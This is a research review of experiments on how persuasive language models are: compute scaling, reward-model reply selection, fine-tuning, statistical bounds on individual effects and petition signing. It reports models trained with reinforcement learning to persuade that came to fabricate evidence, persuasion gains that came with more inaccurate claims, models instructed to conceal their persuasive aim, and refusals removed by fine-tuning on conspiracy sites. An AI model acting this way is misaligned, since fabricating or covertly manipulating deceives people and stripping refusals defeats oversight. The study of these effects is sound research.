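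An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), notes that nobody had trained these models to persuade, so the true ceiling could be higher than it appeared. Later experiments tested such training in conversations, where a model can do more than write one coherent page.

### Scale in conversation

In their UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how the persuasive effect of a conversation varied with training compute across 17 models. The largest model was trained with more than ten thousand times as much compute as the smallest.

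| Models compared | Gain per tenfold increase in compute (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row best isolates the effect of model size, because all its models received the same further training on 100,000 ordinary chat conversations. A flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so conversations showed no clear sign of the flattening found with single messages.

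The third row shows no reliable trend among developers' own models, but its interval is wide enough to include the gains in the other two rows. These models differ in post-training as well as size, and their size is often a guess. The size estimate for GPT-4.5, for example, is based on industry insiders' remarks comparing it with GPT-4.

Some of these models were more persuasive than larger ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both of which were probably much larger. The effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was only 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the two versions differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the difference between their separate estimates.

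The trend across all 17 models suggests that ten times the compute of the most advanced models of early 2025 would add 1.6 points to their effect of 10.6, and a hundred times would add 3.2. OpenAI increased GPT-4o's effect by more than 3.2 points by changing its post-training, intentionally or not. The researchers could not see what had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the new training made GPT-4o more persuasive.

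### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. In one method, supervised fine-tuning, two open Llama models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps the conversations offered little to imitate, since a conversation can look persuasive because the listener was easy to persuade or had answered carelessly the first time.

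The other method used a reward model, and it worked better:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o, together with each participant's opinion afterwards.
2. They trained a separate version of GPT-4o to read an unfinished conversation and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. This was the reward model.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at every turn, or 20 in the third experiment, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

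This raised the average effect of the open models by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The effect of the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Using a reward model to choose replies added only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point baseline of developers' own models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because these models' replies vary less. If the candidates' effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's predictions correlate with those effects at r, then choosing among 12 replies gains 1.63 × r × σ on average. With 20 replies the multiplier rises only to 1.87, but halving σ halves the gain.

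Extra checkable claims can explain only a small part of the improvement in the open models. The reward model added 1.15 such claims per conversation. The same experiments estimated an effect of 0.30 points per claim, so the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point improvement. The reward model may have selected claims more relevant to the listener, or replies that were better in ways a count of claims doesn't measure.

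Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) say in a press release, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, that very small, widely available models can match massive proprietary ones after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning the small model to imitate good conversations barely helped. The improvement came from having a version of GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, choose among the small model's replies. A small open reward model might choose replies nearly as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

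In a study from October 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues found a benefit from supervised training. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive texts, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on a public collection of persuasive arguments. Finally, they used *preference optimization* to teach it to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim.

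Texts from the model trained only on conspiracy websites changed readers' opinions by 0.10 on the study's scale. Persuasion training raised this to 0.18, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added almost nothing, perhaps because its examples came from the same collection of arguments.

This does not contradict the British result, because the two teams started with different models. The British models could already hold an ordinary conversation and were instructed to persuade, while training on conspiracy websites may have left the other model with a lot of room to improve. The study's numbers also deserve some caution, because two of its results can hardly both be right. A supplementary analysis implies that texts by GPT-4 outperformed neutral texts at low, medium and high starting opinions, yet the two groups' average changes were practically identical.

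### The best combination, and its accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much someone could change opinions by combining the best model, instructions, training and personal data. They trained an algorithm on part of the data to predict the average opinion change for each combination of conditions. Then they applied it to the remaining conversations and measured the actual effect in the 500 with the highest predictions. Picking the conversations with the largest observed changes would have exaggerated the effect, because some of those changes were due to chance.

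That effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Personalization probably contributed little, since it added less than half a point on average.

The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. An automated fact-checker rated 30 per cent of the claims in these 500 conversations as inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent overall. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The conversations also contained four times as many claims. Multiplying the averages gives about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one.

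Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 | +4.9 |

Greater persuasiveness did not always come with lower accuracy, though. Among open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The reward model produced a fairly large gain in persuasion and reduced accuracy only a little. Instructions reduced accuracy more. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

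In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Training a model only on how much it changes people's views therefore does almost nothing to reward accuracy.

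Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested what such training does to small models. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens the behaviour that earns the highest reward. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's stated probability of convicting rose.

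Before training, the models invented about one piece of evidence per trial when they faced a sceptical juror. After 100 training steps, they invented more than six. In one case from 1804, a man had shot someone he apparently took for a ghost, and the prosecutor asserted, with no support in the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The models also made up more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, neither of which was part of the training.

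As training went on, the models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so these were not simply deliberate lies. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best balance between persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest example conversations, and a penalty for misconduct.

The juror was simulated, which limits what these results mean for people. After training, both models raised the sceptical juror's probability of convicting from 10 per cent to about 96 per cent. No experiment with human participants has produced an average shift close to that size. The models may have learned what works on a language model, such as telling the juror outright to update its belief. But the study shows how easily models can start to fabricate when they are rewarded only for persuasion.

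### Tests of newer models

The most advanced models behind the 2025 trend lines were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) partly updates the comparison. It tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments, in August and November 2025. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The main outcome was whether people supported the assigned side, so the effects below are in people per hundred.

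Compared with a placebo, conversations in favour of the tuition policy persuaded 20.3 more people in every hundred in August, and a campaign video persuaded 13.5 more. Conversations against the minimum wage persuaded 13.6 more. A technical fault had blanked out the video against the minimum wage, so the researchers used an earlier experiment with similar participants to estimate its effect at 5.9. AI clearly did better in both cases, but the comparison is also between formats. The videos lasted at most a minute, while the chats typically had seven turns and about 600 words from the model.

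Claude models were the most persuasive overall in both experiments, and Grok 4 was usually the least. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because in the November experiment every model argued against the participant's existing view. Grok 4 appeared in both, so the table shows each model's lead over Grok 4, averaged over the two issues.

| Developer | Model in August 2025 | Lead over Grok 4 | Model in November 2025 | Lead over Grok 4 |
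|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | Gemini 3 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −0.4 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |

All three developers' newer models did better against the yardstick than their older ones, by 1 to 4 people in every hundred. Each of these gains is uncertain by several points, but together they suggest that persuasiveness was still rising in late 2025. The position a model argued for mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 26.2 people in every hundred when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one, though it argued the two positions to different groups of people, which may explain part of the gap.

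Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to use facts and evidence, which had worked well in the UK, did not work for every model. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Averaged over all models, it made no clear difference. Facts may still persuade people, but asking a new model for more of them does not reliably make it more persuasive.

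A language model then rated 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest association with opinion change, while citing sources and numbers had practically none. Arguing with the participant was associated with smaller changes. Causation could run the other way in both cases, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees with it and to argue with someone who doesn't.

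The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was consistently the most persuasive. The average effect of 13.9 points happens to match the 2025 trend line's prediction for a hundredfold increase in compute. But the longer conversations (typically 14 minutes), the instructions to use information, and the debaters' choice of issues could each have raised the effect without a better model.

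In conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, three newer models also moved undecided people further than GPT-4o had, though again in separate experiments. The evidence suggests that newer models are more persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from training.

Developers also monitor persuasion as a safety risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the four areas where severe risks from future models seem most likely. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. This threshold is closer to the concern about rare, large effects than an average on an agreement scale is.

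### Does a higher average mean more extreme effects?

A more persuasive model doesn't necessarily produce more extreme effects. The example below compares the average British conversation with the best combination. It assumes that individual effects follow a bell curve, and its standard deviations are invented.

| Average effect (points) | Standard deviation (points) | People in 10,000 moved more than 50 points |
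|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 15 | 34 |
| 15.9 | 15 | 115 |
| 15.9 | 12 | 22 |
| 15.9 | 20 | 441 |

If the best model, instructions and training move everyone 6.5 points further and the standard deviation stays at 15, more than three times as many people pass the 50-point mark. But if the effects also become more uniform, and the standard deviation falls to 12, fewer people pass it than before the gain.

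Some evidence suggests that models become more persuasive partly by failing less often. Larger models seem to have written better single messages mainly because they stopped writing incoherent ones, which raises the average without making the best messages stronger. Developers' post-training may likewise make replies more consistent. On the other hand, the combined conditions had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed, who also have the most room to move. None of these results measures the spread of individual effects, so we can't tell from them which row of the table is closest to the truth.

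Better training could also make extreme effects more common by letting more people try to produce them. In the 2024 single-message study, an open model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples was as persuasive as Meta's own chat version of a 7-billion-parameter model. Dalmiere and colleagues used a free model and public data, and removed the model's refusals themselves. Someone else could do the same even if a developer made its own chatbot refuse such requests.

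Data on what persuades people is hard to obtain. Hackenburg and colleagues have not released most of their 2026 transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with each participant's change of opinion could help others train persuasive models. Simulated listeners, like the jurors of Wei and colleagues, are a cheaper substitute for human participants, but nobody has shown that the skills a model learns by persuading them carry over to people.

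If these obstacles fall and ten times as many groups run equally large persuasion campaigns, there will be about ten times as many extreme effects, even if no single conversation becomes more likely to produce one. Each group would still have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot.

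## Are some people moved far more than the average?

A conversation with a language model almost certainly moves some people further than others, but nobody has measured how widely the individual effects vary. Researchers can see how far each person's rating changed, but they can't tell how much of that change the conversation caused, because ratings also change on their own. They can compare the average effect in different groups and calculate limits on how many people could have moved a long way.

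### Changes are not effects

Suppose someone rates a statement at 40, talks with a model and then rates it at 70. If they had chatted about the weather instead, they might have answered 50 the second time, perhaps because they had misread the statement at first. The conversation's effect on them is then 20 points, and the other 10 would have happened anyway:

change = effect + drift,

where drift is the change the same person would have shown without the persuasive conversation.

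In the public data from the British experiments on policy issues, the changes in rating among people who talked with a model have a standard deviation of about 16 points on a typical issue. About one person in five moved away from the position the model was defending. These figures do not establish that the effects vary widely or that backlash is frequent, because ratings also drift for reasons unrelated to the conversation. If the conversation raised everyone's rating by exactly 9 points, and drift followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 12 points, about 23 per cent of people would still end up lower than they started.

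The control group shows how much ratings drift. Exercise scientists use control groups in the same way to find out whether training improves some people's fitness more than others'. As *A Statistical Framework to Interpret Individual Response to Intervention* explains, changes in a control group reflect only measurement error and natural fluctuation, while changes in a treated group also reflect differences in effect. If effect and drift are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

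variance of changes in the treated group = variance of changes in the control group + variance of effects.

If the standard deviation is 16 points in the treated group and 12 in the control group, the variance of effects is 16² − 12² = 112, which gives a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. A precise estimate needs a large sample. If changes follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 5.5 to 13.9 points with 100 people in each group, and from 9.3 to 11.7 with 1,000.

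### When effect and drift are related

Independence is a strong assumption. If effect and drift have a correlation of ρ, and effects have a standard deviation of σ, the numbers in the example must satisfy

256 = 144 + σ² + 2 × ρ × 12 × σ.

| Correlation between effect and drift (ρ) | Standard deviation of effects (σ) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 28.0 |
| −0.5 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 10.6 |
| +0.5 | 6.2 |
| +1 | 4.0 |

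The same two observed numbers are therefore compatible with effects that vary by 4 points or by 28. A negative correlation seems more likely than a positive one, because the scale has a maximum. Someone who would have drifted up to 90 anyway can gain only 10 more points, so a large upward drift tends to go with a small effect. If the correlation is negative, 10.6 is an underestimate.

A conversation may also make people answer more carefully. *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations*, a review of exercise studies, names equal within-person variation in the two groups as a basic assumption of the method. That may be reasonable for a fitness test, but nine minutes of thinking about immigration could well reduce careless clicking in the second survey. The treated group's answers would then be less noisy than the control group's, and the subtraction would remove too much.

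Sometimes the control group's changes vary more than the treated group's. As *A Systematic Review Examining the Approaches Used to Estimate Interindividual Differences* points out, the formula then has no answer, because a negative number has no real square root. People may still have responded differently. If a conversation brought everyone to a rating of about 70, for example, the final ratings would be close together because people who started at 20 had moved much further than people who started at 60. An identical effect on everyone would leave the spread unchanged, so a clearly smaller spread is also evidence that effects vary.

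Even if we knew the correct standard deviation, we could not tell how many people move far more than the average. Suppose the average effect is 9.4 points, as in the British experiments, and the standard deviation is 10.6. If effects follow a bell curve, about 6 people in 100,000 move more than 50 points. But the average and standard deviation would be the same if 3.2 per cent of people moved 67.5 points and everyone else moved 7.5. In that case, more than 3,000 people in 100,000 would move more than 50 points.

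Measuring the same people repeatedly would be more informative. *An appraisal of the SDIR as an estimate of true individual differences* notes that putting each person through both training and a control period several times could in theory separate the sources of variation, but would take a lot of time and money. Hearing an argument can't be undone, so a persuasion study would have to use a new issue each time and include some neutral chats as controls. If the same people repeatedly changed their views by a large amount, and only after persuasive conversations, they would be unusually persuadable in general.

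The British data may already allow a version of this, since some people took part more than once (the 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people). *Talk2AI* (2026) is another possible source. Its dataset links more than 30,000 turns of repeated conversations with AI to psychological profiles and to measures of persuasion after each session. Any such analysis needs to include occasions when no one tried to persuade the participants. Otherwise, people whose ratings always vary will look persuadable.

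### What the average allows

An average does limit how many people can have moved a long way, provided that nobody moves backward. If a share p of people move 50 points or more, they contribute at least 50 × p points to the average, and everybody else contributes at least zero. With an average of 9.4 points,

50 × p ≤ 9.4, so p ≤ 18.8 per cent.

By the same reasoning, at most 47 per cent of people can have moved 20 points or more, and at most 12 per cent can have moved 80 or more. The limits are looser for people who disagreed at the start. Their average effect was 15.2 points, so up to 30 per cent of them could have moved 50 points or more. In the most persuasive conditions, their average was 26.1 points, which raises that limit to 52 per cent.

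These figures are ceilings, and reaching one would require everyone else to stay exactly where they were. The average sets no useful minimum.

The assumption that nobody moves backward may also be wrong. Guess and Coppock (2020) trace the idea of backlash to a 1944 book by Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, who mentioned "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. If one person in five moved back by 10 points, that would lower the average by 2 points, which the others would have to offset. The largest share who could have moved forward by 50 points would then rise from 18.8 to 22.8 per cent. If people could move back by any amount, the average alone would allow that share to reach 73 per cent. Such a result would be very strange, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how people respond.

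### What the two sets of ratings reveal

The full distributions of final ratings contain more information than their averages. Researchers can sometimes use them to prove that at least a certain share of people moved a long way, without assuming anything about backlash or drift.

Let F0(y) be the share of the control group whose final rating is y or lower, and let F1(y) be the same share for the treated group. Because assignment to the groups was random, F0 describes, apart from chance error, how the whole sample would have answered without the conversation, and F1 describes how it would have answered with it.

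Now pick a rating y and a distance t. Without the conversation, a share F0(y) of people would end at y or below. With the conversation, a share F1(y + t) end at y + t or below. Even if all of these people came from the group that would otherwise have ended at y or below, they could account for only F1(y + t) of that group. The rest, at least F0(y) − F1(y + t), would have ended at y or below but in fact end above y + t, so the conversation moved them by more than t. This is true for every y, so we can choose the one that gives the largest result:

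share moved by more than t ≥ the largest value, over all y, of F0(y) − F1(y + t).

If the result is negative, the minimum is simply zero.

The table applies this to a move of more than 20 points, with y = 30 and invented percentages.

| People included | Control group at 30 or below | Treated group at 50 or below | Minimum share moved more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 35% | 42% | 0% |
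| Those who first answered 10 to 30 | 95% | 70% | 25% |

Among all participants, the comparison cannot show that anyone moved more than 20 points, because their opinions differed so much to begin with. Among those who started between 10 and 30, the conversation must have moved at least a quarter by more than 20 points. If this group makes up a fifth of the sample, at least 5 per cent of all participants moved that far. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) credits Fan and Park with showing that taking people's known characteristics into account can tighten these limits and never loosens them. Many persuasion experiments record a first rating, so researchers could calculate such minimums from existing data.

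Similar reasoning gives a maximum for the share of people who moved more than 20 points. Suppose that, among the people who first answered 10 to 30, 45 per cent of the treated group end at 30 or below, while 15 per cent of the control group end below 10. Then at least 30 per cent would end at 30 or below with the conversation and at 10 or above without it. These people cannot have moved more than 20 points, so at most 70 per cent did. The share that moved more than 20 points is therefore between 25 and 70 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

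These limits are called Makarov bounds, after the mathematician who proved the general result in the early 1980s. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) states them formally and applies them to medical treatments. Each limit is the best possible for a single distance t, but it may be impossible to reach the limits for all distances at the same time. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) describes finding the exact set of possible effect distributions as an open problem, and *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) examines when a given limit can be reached.

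Extra assumptions can narrow the range considerably. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) estimates how much quitting smoking during pregnancy raises a baby's birth weight. The Makarov bounds put the median gain between 0 and 843 grams, and ruling out certain combinations of outcomes narrows this to between 0 and 457 grams. In a persuasion experiment, assuming that no participant moves away from the position being argued for would be a similar restriction, and the narrower range would be only as credible as that assumption.

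For a yes-or-no outcome, the limits can be surprisingly tight. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) gives them for the share of people whom a treatment affects negatively. In the first of the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories, 27.4 per cent of the people who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The conversation could have moved at most 2.4 per cent of people from doubt to belief, because only that share would have ended in doubt without it. Apart from sampling error, the limits on the share it moved from belief to doubt are therefore 25.0 and 27.4 per cent.

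That is good evidence that the conversation affected people differently, though some of those who crossed the midpoint may have needed only a small push.

### Which groups move further?

Researchers can also look for groups with unusually large average effects. Lin and colleagues did this for their Canadian and Polish election experiments with a *causal forest*, which builds many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits participants by characteristics such as age or income, at the points where the estimated effect differs most between the two sides. The average of the trees predicts the effect for people with any combination of these characteristics. Lin and colleagues trained the forest on part of the data and estimated the effects on the rest.

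In Canada, general trust in AI was the most important of the 19 characteristics included in the forest, and effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, the most important characteristic was age, with smaller effects among older participants. In their replies in the journal's *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues add that effects across their experiments were smaller among people who were more involved in politics, and that they found no differences by gender, education or race. Conversations still had a significant effect on people with little trust in AI and on people who were highly involved in politics.

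A referee objected that the manuscript treated these results as if they confirmed a prediction, and the published supplement labels them exploratory. That caution is justified because the Canadian analysis used the main version of the conversation, which had only 766 participants. The forest also ranks characteristics by how often it splits on them, and age offers many more places to split than gender does.

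The researchers did not randomize trust in AI, so it might cause larger effects or might only correlate with something else that does, such as a general readiness to agree. A causal forest also can't find a rare type of person if none of the recorded characteristics identify them. If one young Polish voter in a hundred moved 80 points, the forest would spread that movement over all young Polish voters and add 0.8 points to their average.

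Some differences between groups arise mainly because answers cannot go past the end of the scale. In the US election experiment, Harris supporters gave their chance of voting as a percentage. Among those who initially answered less than 100, talking with the pro-Harris model instead of the pro-Trump one raised the later answer by 5.2 points. Among those who had already answered 100, the difference was 0.5 points. The second group may have been just as responsive, but their answers could not go any higher.

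Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots were better at persuading a candidate's opponents than at mobilizing existing supporters. Part of that difference probably has the same cause.

### The Massachusetts ballot measure

The experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs measured support from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). It dealt with the ends of the scale more directly, by giving people with extreme views only the case against their own side, so that everyone had room to move toward the position they heard.

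| View before the conversation | People | Comparison | Difference in support (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 99 | Case for the measure, against control | +14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| Not extreme | 193 | Case for the measure, against case opposing it | +22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | Case opposing the measure, against control | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

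Strong opponents seem to have moved more than twice as far as strong supporters. But the difference is 9.3 points, with an interval from about 0 to 18.6, so the two groups may have been equally persuadable. They also heard different arguments. Chen and colleagues found that arguments for a policy moved more people than arguments against one, so the strong opponents may have heard more persuasive arguments.

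Strong opponents are particularly useful for studying individual effects because they started near the bottom of the scale. If nearly everyone in the control group stayed near zero, each treated person's final rating would be close to their individual effect. The reported standard error of 4.4 points suggests that final ratings varied by about 22 points around the group averages, if the two groups had similar sizes and spreads. That is a lot for people who started with almost the same answer, and some may have moved 40 or 50 points while many barely moved. But part of the variation may have come from the control group, and a graph of the two groups' final ratings would help show how much. Since the average effect was 14.8 points, at most 30 per cent of strong opponents could have moved 50 points, if none moved backward.

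### Does a small gain from tailoring mean that people respond alike?

Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small gain from personalization. They argue that because tailoring depends on people responding differently to different messages, this result favours theories that assume such responses vary little over theories that assume they vary a lot.

The argument is sound for one kind of variation but doesn't apply to the kind that matters most for extreme effects. Suppose three people could each hear either of two messages.

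| Person | Effect of message A | Effect of message B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 52 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 0 | 2 |

Message B is better for all three, so a persuader gains nothing by learning about them to tailor the message, even though Ann moves 13 times as far as Ben. Tailoring helps only when different messages work best for different people. Hewitt and Tappin, whom Hackenburg and colleagues cite, call this rank heterogeneity.

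A small gain from personalization is not strong evidence that the same message is best for everyone, because the model may be bad at predicting which message will work best on each person.

In the British results, the average effect was almost 6 points higher among participants who initially disagreed than among participants as a whole, a difference far larger than the gain from tailoring. Some of that difference is probably because participants who already agreed had less room to move up the scale.

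Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which new information moved people in the same direction, by similar amounts, whatever their starting beliefs or demographic group. This is better evidence against large differences between groups, but it leaves open how much people vary within a group, for the same reason that a causal forest can miss a rare type of person. For example, if 1% of men and 1% of women respond very strongly, the average effect could still be the same for men and women.

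### Estimates for single issues

The British researchers have published their aggregated data and analysis code, which makes it possible to estimate a separate effect for each issue. For about 600 issues in the second and third experiments, the estimates range from roughly −12 to +38 points, with a standard deviation of about 6. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that conversations backfire on some issues and are extremely persuasive on others.

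Most of these estimates, however, compare 50 to 70 people who talked with a model against three to six people in the control group. The researchers assigned hundreds of issues and never meant to analyze each one separately. If one of five control participants carelessly gives a second answer that is 50 points too low, the estimated effect rises by 10 points.

The expected noise is easy to calculate. Take 60 treated people whose changes have a standard deviation of 16 points, and four control participants whose changes have a standard deviation of 12. The standard error of the estimated effect is

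√(16²/60 + 12²/4) ≈ 6.3 points.

Even if the true effect were identical on every issue, the estimates would vary about as much as they do. The largest, nearly 38 points for raising the inheritance tax threshold, is probably a large overestimate because it is the highest of about 600 noisy estimates and compares 50 treated people with five in the control group.

True effects may well differ between issues, but these estimates can't show by how much. The control participants are much more useful when pooled across issues. Even three on each of 600 issues would give 1,800 people, enough for a decent estimate of how much ratings drift without persuasion. A reanalysis could compare the pooled control group's rating changes with the treated group's, or calculate Makarov bounds separately for people who started low, in the middle or high on the scale.

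### How rare an outcome can a survey rule out?

Suppose researchers had looked for some extreme outcome among all 42,357 people in the British experiments and found no cases. If the outcome happens to a share p of people, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. For 42,357 people, 3/n is about 1 in 14,000.

With 95 per cent confidence, finding no cases would rule out only rates above about 1 in 14,000. A rate just below that would still mean about 3,500 people in a country of fifty million adults. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the experiments would most likely contain no cases. The real limit is probably higher than 1 in 14,000, because participants who were only in a control group don't count.

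The calculation also assumes that researchers can tell when the conversation caused the outcome. They could if the outcome almost never happened otherwise, but ratings sometimes change by a very large amount because people misread questions or click carelessly. Suppose that 10 people in 10,000 move 80 points for these reasons, and that the conversation raises that number to 11. An experiment would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

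The limit applies only to measured outcomes. The British surveys covered opinions on policy, so they could not have detected someone quitting a job or cutting off their family because of what a chatbot told them. Severe cases in ordinary use may be of this kind.

The limit also applies only to the kind of people who enrol. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in the *Peer Review File* that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may be easier to persuade than those who don't. If so, average effects in the general population would be smaller. But the studies could understate extreme outcomes, because people in a mental health crisis may be unusually easy to influence and unlikely to take part in these studies.

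## Do the effects reach action and life outside a survey?

The effects extend to small actions. In randomized experiments, talking with a language model for a few minutes led more people to sign real petitions and give away real money. There is much less evidence from outside paid surveys, mainly a covert experiment on Reddit and developers' counts of users who may be losing touch with reality. Those counts include outcomes far more severe than any experiment could ethically produce, but nobody knows how many of them the chatbots caused.

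### Signing with a name and an email address

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments, from September 2025 and March 2026, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Each participant received one of eight real petitions at random, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About one in five had a neutral chat instead, for example about recycling.

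To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and click a button. They could stop at any point. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The experiments used different models, instructions and petitions, so the larger effect in the second doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to sign.

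The conversation also increased donations. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and they gave the organization 8 pence more on average (4.9 percentage points more of the bonus) because of the conversation. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the organization keep the money they had raised, rather than switch it to another charity. In the second experiment, participants decided where to send 25 pence, and the conversation made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the organization.

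The least convincing result came from a test of effort. Participants could click up to 100 times, earning the organization 3 pence per click. The persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but without the data from the petition on child poverty, that difference was no longer statistically significant.

The effects on signing are similar to, and often larger than, those in earlier experiments with other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. But some of the effect may come from being asked, because the control group had not discussed the cause with anyone when the petition appeared on their screens. In the second experiment, the researchers tested eight strategies, including emotional appeals, warnings about later regret and help with planning when and how to act. The weakest raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, and the strongest, which let the model combine all the others,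 raised it by 23.7. If skilful argument produced most of the effect, the results would probably have varied more between such different strategies. Comparing them with a plain written request to sign would show how much the conversation adds.

### Opinion and action did not move together

Support for the petitions rose as well, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of instructions, making 15 versions of the conversation. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

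There are too few versions to rule out a real relationship. The 95 per cent interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.47 to +0.55, and for the second from −0.60 to +0.79.

The results for factual arguments are more convincing. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at changing opinions in both experiments, but they produced no extra signatures in the first and the fewest of all eight strategies in the second. Versions that left participants feeling they had learned more also changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). The advantage of factual arguments in changing opinions may therefore not carry over to action.

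All these correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individual people, so they could be close to zero even if, within each version, the people who signed were exactly those whose opinions had moved. The researchers therefore also compared people who already supported the petition with people who did not. Attitudes changed mostly among non-supporters, while behaviour changed mostly among existing supporters. This analysis was exploratory, but a further check indicated that the pattern wasn't just a result of supporters already being at the top of the attitude scale.

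The invented numbers below show why this matters for anyone looking for large effects.

| Group | People | Average rise in support (points out of 100) | Extra signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already supportive | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Not yet supportive | 50 | 14 | 3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 8 | 13 |

A researcher who had only the opinion ratings would look for the strongest effects among the non-supporters and overlook the group that supplied 10 of the 13 extra signatures. Researchers could overlook tail effects in the same way if extreme acts usually come from people who already held the view and needed only a push. Even perfect measurements of opinion change wouldn't detect those effects. Conversely, someone whose rating rises by 60 points may never act on it. Signing a petition takes little effort, though, and these experiments can't show whether the pattern also holds for acts that require serious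 sacrifice.

### Giving away money

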